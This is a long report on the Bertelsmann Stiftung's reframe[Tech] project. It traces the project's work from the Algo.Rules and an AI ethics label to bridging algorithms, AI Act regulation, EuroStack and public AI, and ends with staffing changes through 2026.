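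The nine rules were too general to guide developers' daily work, so the team and iRights.Lab wrote guides for particular groups. Puntschuh and Fetic's *Algo.Rules* (2020) explains step by step how developers and their managers can apply them. The German edition, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules Praxisleitfaden*, cites a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents wanted practical help with thinking about the social effects of their work. A separate paper dealt with the role of executives.

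Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020) was a guide for public authorities. The project identified eleven roles in public administration that help shape an algorithmic system. Julia Gundlach told ERGO that this showed how important it was to assign responsibility clearly and early. She compared the people involved to an orchestra, in which every musician is responsible for the sound and nobody can blame the instruments.

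### The AI ethics label

The project also belonged to the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary consortium, and helped it develop a label for AI systems. The group published its proposal, *From Principles to Practice*, in April 2020. It proposed making ethical values measurable by breaking them down into criteria and then into observable features.

To rate Firm X's transparency, for example, which cannot be observed directly, an assessor can check whether the firm tells applicants about the software, records where its training data came from and explains rejections. If it does all three, it deserves a better rating than a competitor that only puts a notice on its website. Buyers could then compare products without studying the code, and a public authority could demand a minimum rating in its tenders.

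Someone still has to make the difficult decisions about which features to choose and whether a good explanation can make up for poor records. A good transparency rating is also weak evidence of fairness, since a firm can be open about a discriminatory system. Unless buyers or the law require a label, companies with bad ratings can do without one.

### Do voluntary guidelines change anything?

Algo.Rules was one of many sets of ethical guidelines. Between May and October 2019, Veronika Thiel searched for such guidelines on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, whose work the foundation had helped to fund, and found 109 from 95 organisations. In *Viel Lärm um Wenig* (roughly "much ado about little", 2020), she examined how many had any means of enforcement.

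Thiel did not expect this of everyone, since a civil society group can call for good behaviour but has no power to enforce it. She therefore concentrated on 32 documents that seemed to commit a company or an association's members to something. Only three of these had a clear mechanism for putting the commitment into practice. Another four mentioned oversight, but its authority was unclear. Even counting all seven, that is about 6 per cent of all the guidelines.

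Thiel cites Apple as an example of what can happen without enforcement. The company belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members promise to work to protect privacy, but its employees listened to recordings of people talking to its voice assistant, Siri. According to Thiel, Apple stopped this only when it faced a class action. She thinks such failures happen mainly because companies still put profit well before ethics. She wants an "Ethics Inside" seal for software that strongly influences people's lives, and suggests regulating such software like medical devices.

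Thiel does not mention Algo.Rules or the Bertelsmann Stiftung, but much of her argument applies to them. The rules use the word "must" throughout, yet nobody checks compliance and there is no penalty for ignoring them. The team had studied the Hippocratic oath and the German press code and concluded that broad participation was one of the most important factors in a code's success. Participation can win supporters for a code without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

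The project had a partial answer. Its launch post already called implementation the real challenge and invited companies and institutions to try out the rules. The guides and the label were attempts to help with implementation, and the label resembles the seal that Thiel had in mind. In 2021, Gundlach told ERGO that companies would ideally use the guiding questions to develop their own principles and procedures, because their needs differ. This is a reasonable defence of Algo.Rules as a starting point, but it does not address companies that don't want to use the rules at all.

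Most signs of uptake come from education and public debate. Futurium's *How do we get ethics factored into the coding?* presented the rules to visitors of the Berlin museum's website. lehrerweb.wien's *Algo.Rules*, a worksheet for schools in Vienna, has pupils read and summarise the rules in a lesson on the film *Coded Bias*. The project usually cited the number of people who had helped to write the rules, about 400 at the launch and almost 500 later. Their participation is a sign of interest but does not show that a company or public authority changed a system because of the rules.

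### Uses for the common good

The project also looked for systems worth building. Its main example was the allocation of daycare places, the subject of the June 2021 paper. Places are scarce and parents depend on them, so a fairer or quicker allocation would noticeably help families. Overdiek and Petersen later found that the public was sceptical about the benefits of algorithms, and argued that people needed to see more good uses in everyday life.

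Daycare was already a hard case, though. In a survey in January 2022, half a year after the paper, 63 per cent of respondents wanted humans alone to allocate places, without even a computer's suggestion. Of the 17 uses in the survey, only monitoring nursing home patients met more resistance, at 66 per cent. The team had known that acceptance might be a problem, since the 2020 Allensbach survey had focused on it.

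The 2022 result may reflect people's general unease more than their opinion of any particular system. The interviewers did not describe how the software would work or who would set its priorities. A parent who dislikes the idea of a computer judging families might feel differently about one that applies criteria published by the town council. Beining's example of the Boston school buses suggests that a city would have to explain how its system works and who sets the priorities before introducing it.

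The New New fellowship gave the foundation some experience, on a modest scale, of supporting projects designed by people outside it. According to reframe[Tech]'s *Algorithms for the Common Good*, 24 fellows worked on twelve projects for six months. The foundation also supported Unding, an initiative that, according to ERGO, helps people who want to question automated decisions.

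## What reframe[Tech] produced, and its place in the foundation since 2022

From the July 2024 strategy update to June 2026, the foundation listed ten new publications on the project's English news page, *Projektnachrichten*. By a rough count, six are about digital infrastructure, three about AI regulation and one about the risks of large AI models. None is about the welfare state, although that was one of the four missions. The page is incomplete, since it omits a German guide to AI skills from 2025, but it gives a fair idea of what the foundation wanted an international audience to notice.

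### Public administration and regulation

The work on skills followed the announced plan most closely. In 2022 the team promised to find out what public employees need to know about AI, and it first published on the subject in 2023. A new version, *Orientierung im Kompetenzdschungel 2.0* ("Finding your way through the skills jungle 2.0"), came out in 2025 and is listed on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Publikationen* page. According to the foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the team also drew up profiles of the AI skills that public administration needs. Profiles make sense because an official who buys software needs different knowledge from a caseworker who must decide whether to trust its forecast.

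The German AI transparency register, a prominent item in the 2022 plan, is much harder to trace. The foundation did not mention it in its account of the project's work in 2025, and none of the ten newest publications in the October 2026 catalogue is about it. The register had evidently lost its prominence by then, but the team may still have worked on it in 2023 and 2024, when most of the campaigning would have taken place.

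As the AI Act progressed, the team published a study of AI supervision in Germany in May 2024 and a later one on tensions between the Act and existing rules. It also ran a series of discussions on how Germany should apply the Act, covering generative AI, technical standards and economic conditions.

In 2025 the debate turned to simplification. On 19 November the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the AI Act, the Data Act and other digital laws and make them work together better. The foundation contributed a white paper and a study on making AI regulation more coherent and practical without weakening the protection of fundamental rights. The team's focus had shifted since 2020, when it wanted more protection for people in cases where software only prepares a decision.

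Those two aims can conflict. A company like Firm X may see a duty to document its system as red tape, even though those documents may be the only way for a rejected candidate to find out how the ranking worked.

### Welfare organisations

The 2022 plan included a technology fellowship for social organisations. Like the register, it is missing from the foundation's account of 2025 and from the newest publications, though it may have run before then. Efforts to interest welfare organisations in AI did continue. Julia Gundlach, who headed the project, wrote in an article for Caritas, the Catholic welfare association, that such organisations still rarely used AI. She wanted this to change quickly, to prepare welfare services for the future and because she thought their involvement would lead to better AI applications.

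The foundation also helped organise the Digital Social Summit, a conference on AI and civil society, in January 2024 and contributed to its workshops. In 2025 the team studied the systemic risks of large AI models and how to give public-interest organisations guidance on them. Such guidance is useful to a care provider choosing software, but it doesn't solve the lack of development money that Gundlach and Hullin had described in 2024.

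### Social media and bridging algorithms

The project's work on social media began before the 2024 strategy. The team published an interactive explanation of "bridging algorithms" in 2023, and reframe[Tech]'s *Use Cases* dates the English version to 22 January 2024. Platforms rank posts largely by how likely people are to click on, share or comment on them, because attention brings advertising revenue. The team argued in reframe[Tech]'s *How algorithms can improve digital discourse* that this favours provocative posts. Platforms could also consider how likely people from different groups are to agree with a post.

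The team's main example is Polis, an open-source tool from a US nonprofit. Participants vote on short statements about a question, such as how to deal with traffic in German cities. The software identifies groups of people who vote alike and then looks for statements that have support across the groups. One simple way to rank the statements is to multiply the shares of supporters in each group, as in this invented example with 1,000 participants:

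| Statement | Support in group A (700 people) | Support in group B (300 people) | Total votes in favour | Shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars from the city centre | 90% | 5% | 645 | 0.045 |
| Build more bicycle parking at stations | 60% | 65% | 615 | 0.39 |

A simple count puts the ban first because group A is larger. Multiplying the shares puts bicycle parking well ahead, since low support in either group lowers the result. A ranking by engagement would probably favour the ban too, because people would argue about it more.

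In 2015 the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used Polis to ask the public about the arrival of the ride-hailing service UberX. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, works on a similar principle. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if its algorithm predicts that people with opposing views will find it helpful.

The team acknowledged that bridging works best for open questions with many possible answers. It is less suitable for yes-or-no questions and for topics on which people have entrenched positions. This is a considerable limitation, because entrenched disputes most need bridging.

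ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an essay from a Catalan peace institute, describes another weakness. People agree more easily on vague statements than on precise ones, so platitudes can rank highest. In an online dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, some of the most widely shared "values" and "visions" were platitudes. But the dialogue also produced five demands, each with over 90 per cent support on both sides, so bridging can find common ground that people could act on. The essay's author is working on a method to identify statements that are both unambiguous and widely supported.

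An algorithm also cannot find agreement where none exists. X, for example, displays fewer than 10 per cent of Community Notes. ICIP therefore expects the main benefit, at least in the short term, to come from local discussions in which organisers have time to build trust. The reframe[Tech] team had hoped for more from the large platforms.

The team thought money was the main obstacle there. Documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen described experiments in which Facebook gave more weight to agreement across groups, which improved the quality of discussion. According to reframe[Tech], Meta did not follow up on the experiments because people spend less time on a platform with such a ranking. The team called for more research and for platforms to add bridging criteria to their existing systems, and it wanted regulation if they refused.

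Some of this research now exists. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months around the 2024 presidential election, a browser extension changed which posts most participants saw, while a control group kept the usual ranking. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a 100-point scale. Across all five rankings, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it had been growing every two and a half years.

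Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These mixed results weaken the team's assumption that bridging necessarily reduces the time people spend on a platform, although time spent is only a rough guide to revenue.

The study is weaker evidence for the particular method the team recommended. The closest match, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. Two other rankings significantly reduced polarisation on their own, but Diverse Approval did not. One of those two also pushed hostile posts down, and the other simply added news from reliable sources. Diverse Approval may still have had a small effect that the study missed, since only 1,433 people tried it and it started late. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects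 if platforms adopt such rankings themselves, because the people who write posts would adapt and the rankings would reach mobile phones.

In a report published in German in 2025 and in English in 2026, the foundation recommended ways to make decentralised social networks such as Mastodon more visible and effective. On these networks, many operators run connected servers, so no single company decides what everyone sees. Promoting them does not require persuading Meta or X to change, but they need enough users to matter.

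### EuroStack

EuroStack is the project's most expensive proposal by far. The foundation commissioned the 2025 study, which the economist Francesca Bria led. The Mercator Foundation, the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and an institute at University College London supported it. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack*, Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital technology. The study proposes building European alternatives at every level, from chips and networks to cloud computing, software, data and AI.

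Bria's team estimated that this would take about a decade and cost around €300 billion by 2035, starting with a €10 billion technology fund. Public authorities and companies would give preference to European products, possibly under a "Buy European Act". The total is about €30 billion a year, a fraction of the $200 billion that Gundlach and Hullin had cited for four American companies in 2024. EuroStack would therefore have to achieve much more per euro, or concentrate on areas where Europe doesn't need to match this spending.

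The Bertelsmann Stiftung considers the study a success and points out in its annual report that the German government's coalition agreement took up the idea and that the German and French leaders spoke about it at a European summit. This shows that the idea reached governments, which is more than the project could show for Algo.Rules. It is unclear how much credit the foundation deserves, because a cross-party coalition in the European Parliament already supported EuroStack. The mention in the coalition agreement also does not commit anyone to spending €300 billion.

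### Public AI

Bria's plan covers a whole industry, while *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on AI and who controls it. It defines public AI as systems with transparent governance, accountability to the public, fair access to the main components and a clear public purpose. The components form a three-layer "stack" of computing power, data and models. A few companies dominate these layers, so a public body that builds only one of them may still depend on those companies for the rest.

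Sieker and colleagues proposed measures for each layer:

- **Computing power:** Governments would give open-source developers and researchers access to public computing centres and coordinate these centres better.
- **Data:** Public bodies and communities would create high-quality datasets for general use. Because dominant companies could use them too, the datasets would need rules to prevent one-sided exploitation.
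- **Models:** Public funding would sustain at least one fully open-source model with abilities close to those of the best commercial ones, along with smaller, specialised models.

"Fully open-source" is a strict requirement. Many developers call a model open once they release its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Sieker and colleagues also want the code, training data and documentation released, so that others can examine how the developers made the model and build on their work.

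They also proposed a scale for judging how public a project is, taking into account its accessibility, its purpose and who controls it.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares a component that anyone can use | PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models |
| 2 | A company runs a platform that also serves public goals | Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models |
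| 3 | Governments fund computing centres, working with companies | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public funding provides datasets, tests or tools for everyone | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings |
| 5 | A fully open-source model runs on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Data, model and computers are all public | Alia, from Spain |

The scale helps a government see what is missing. To move a project like OLMo to the top level, for instance, the government would have to provide the computers. But the scale measures how public a system is, not how good it is or how people use it.

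The obvious objection is cost, because models have tended to improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power, which favours whoever can spend the most. Sieker and colleagues acknowledge these constraints. They propose coordinating public, private and nonprofit contributors under a new public institution, so that the state does not have to own every layer, and funding more efficient techniques. One existing technique is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one and achieve similar results with less computing power.

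This is a convincing case for small public models with specific tasks, but less so for a model near the frontier, because commercial developers keep moving that frontier and a public model would need repeated new investment. The team examined part of this problem in a policy brief that the foundation published in 2025 with the think tank interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung). The brief assessed whether the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, could achieve their goal of training and running frontier models, and recommended planning them around actual demand.

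*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker 2026), a twelve-page policy brief published on 13 January 2026, applied the idea to the EU and put more emphasis on where the companies come from. The 2025 paper had criticised companies for concentrating power and governments for "AI nationalism". The new brief warned that a small group of non-European firms endangered Europe's strategic autonomy, democratic decision-making and social model. Tarkowski and Sieker's summary on the website of the nonprofit Open Future, *European Public AI Policy Brief*, recommends that the EU use its Frontier AI Initiative to build computing capacity for open-source AI. People elsewhere could still use open models, so the brief does not abandon the earlier position, but it addresses a Europe more worried about dependence.

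### The programme and its people

reframe[Tech] is part of the programme Digitalization and the Common Good, for which Brigitte Mohn is responsible on the foundation's executive board. The programme's aims, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalization and the Common Good* describes them, are effective rules, more uses that serve the common good and the skills to achieve both. These are practically the project's own priorities from 2022. In June 2026 all nine items on the programme's English news page, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Project News*, also appeared on the project's page.

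In 2025 the programme was also working on Upgrade Democracy, a joint project with the foundation's democracy programme. It dealt with social media and was in its final phase. Two smaller exploratory projects covered local data and measuring the impact of social enterprises. The projects were not always strictly separate. For example, Charlotte Freihse and Clara Ruthardt wrote about decentralised platforms on the reframe[Tech] blog, but they worked for the programme rather than specifically for reframe[Tech].

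When the foundation launched reframe[Tech], it promised a "significantly expanded team" in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Ethics of Algorithms" is now "reframe[Tech]"*. In January 2026, reframe[Tech]'s *Team & Contact* listed nine people, seven of them with the project's name in their job title. Gundlach, who had co-written the 2022 and 2024 plans, was no longer among them.

Martin Hullin, her co-author on the 2024 strategy, had also left. He directed the programme until 30 June 2025, and Kirsten Witte, who also heads the foundation's Centre for Sustainable Municipalities, succeeded him the next day. Neither co-author was on the project's team by the time the eighteen-month strategy ended.

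Hullin took digital sovereignty with him to Europe's Future, a programme under a different board member, Daniela Schwarzer. The foundation continued the EuroStack work there through the European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty, which it launched in November 2025 with research institutes from Belgium, France and Poland. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty (ETRS)*, the network maps Europe's technological dependencies, develops ways to measure progress and advises policy makers. Hullin directs the network.

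He is also the contact for *Most Europeans support homegrown digital alternatives*, a survey that the foundation published on 2 November 2026. In it, 67 per cent of respondents across the EU said they would prefer European AI tools, social media and cloud services to the ones they use now if the European ones worked comparably well. That condition matters because building such products is the expensive part of EuroStack.

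The move placed the sovereignty work among specialists in European policy and gave it a network of partners. It also separated this work from the programme whose main question is whether technology serves society. A European cloud company can make Europe less dependent on the United States and still be as secretive or profit-driven as an American one. EuroStack's planners included openness and the public interest among their principles, but the network now has to balance those principles against competitiveness and security.

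### The project in late 2026

The 2024 strategy covered eighteen months, so it ended around January 2026, but the project continued. In June 2026, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *change Magazin* (2026) still listed Digitalization and the Common Good as one of the foundation's programmes. On 22 October, the project's catalogue page was still online and included three publications from 2026.

These three publications are limited evidence of new work. The policy brief on public AI, published in January, built on the 2025 paper, and the report on decentralised social media had already appeared in German. The third publication, on how municipalities can use the EU's Data Act to obtain data from outside sources, is new, but it is closer to the programme's exploratory work on local data than to the four missions.

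The annual report's entry on reframe[Tech] contained no new strategy, although the foundation completed the report in May 2026 and described plans for 2026 in entries on other projects. In June, the latest strategy on the project's English news page was still the July 2024 update. The foundation had not announced an end to reframe[Tech] either, whereas it had described Upgrade Democracy as being in its final phase. The likeliest explanation is that the team was continuing under the 2024 missions, with new leadership and without EuroStack, while the foundation decided what should come next.
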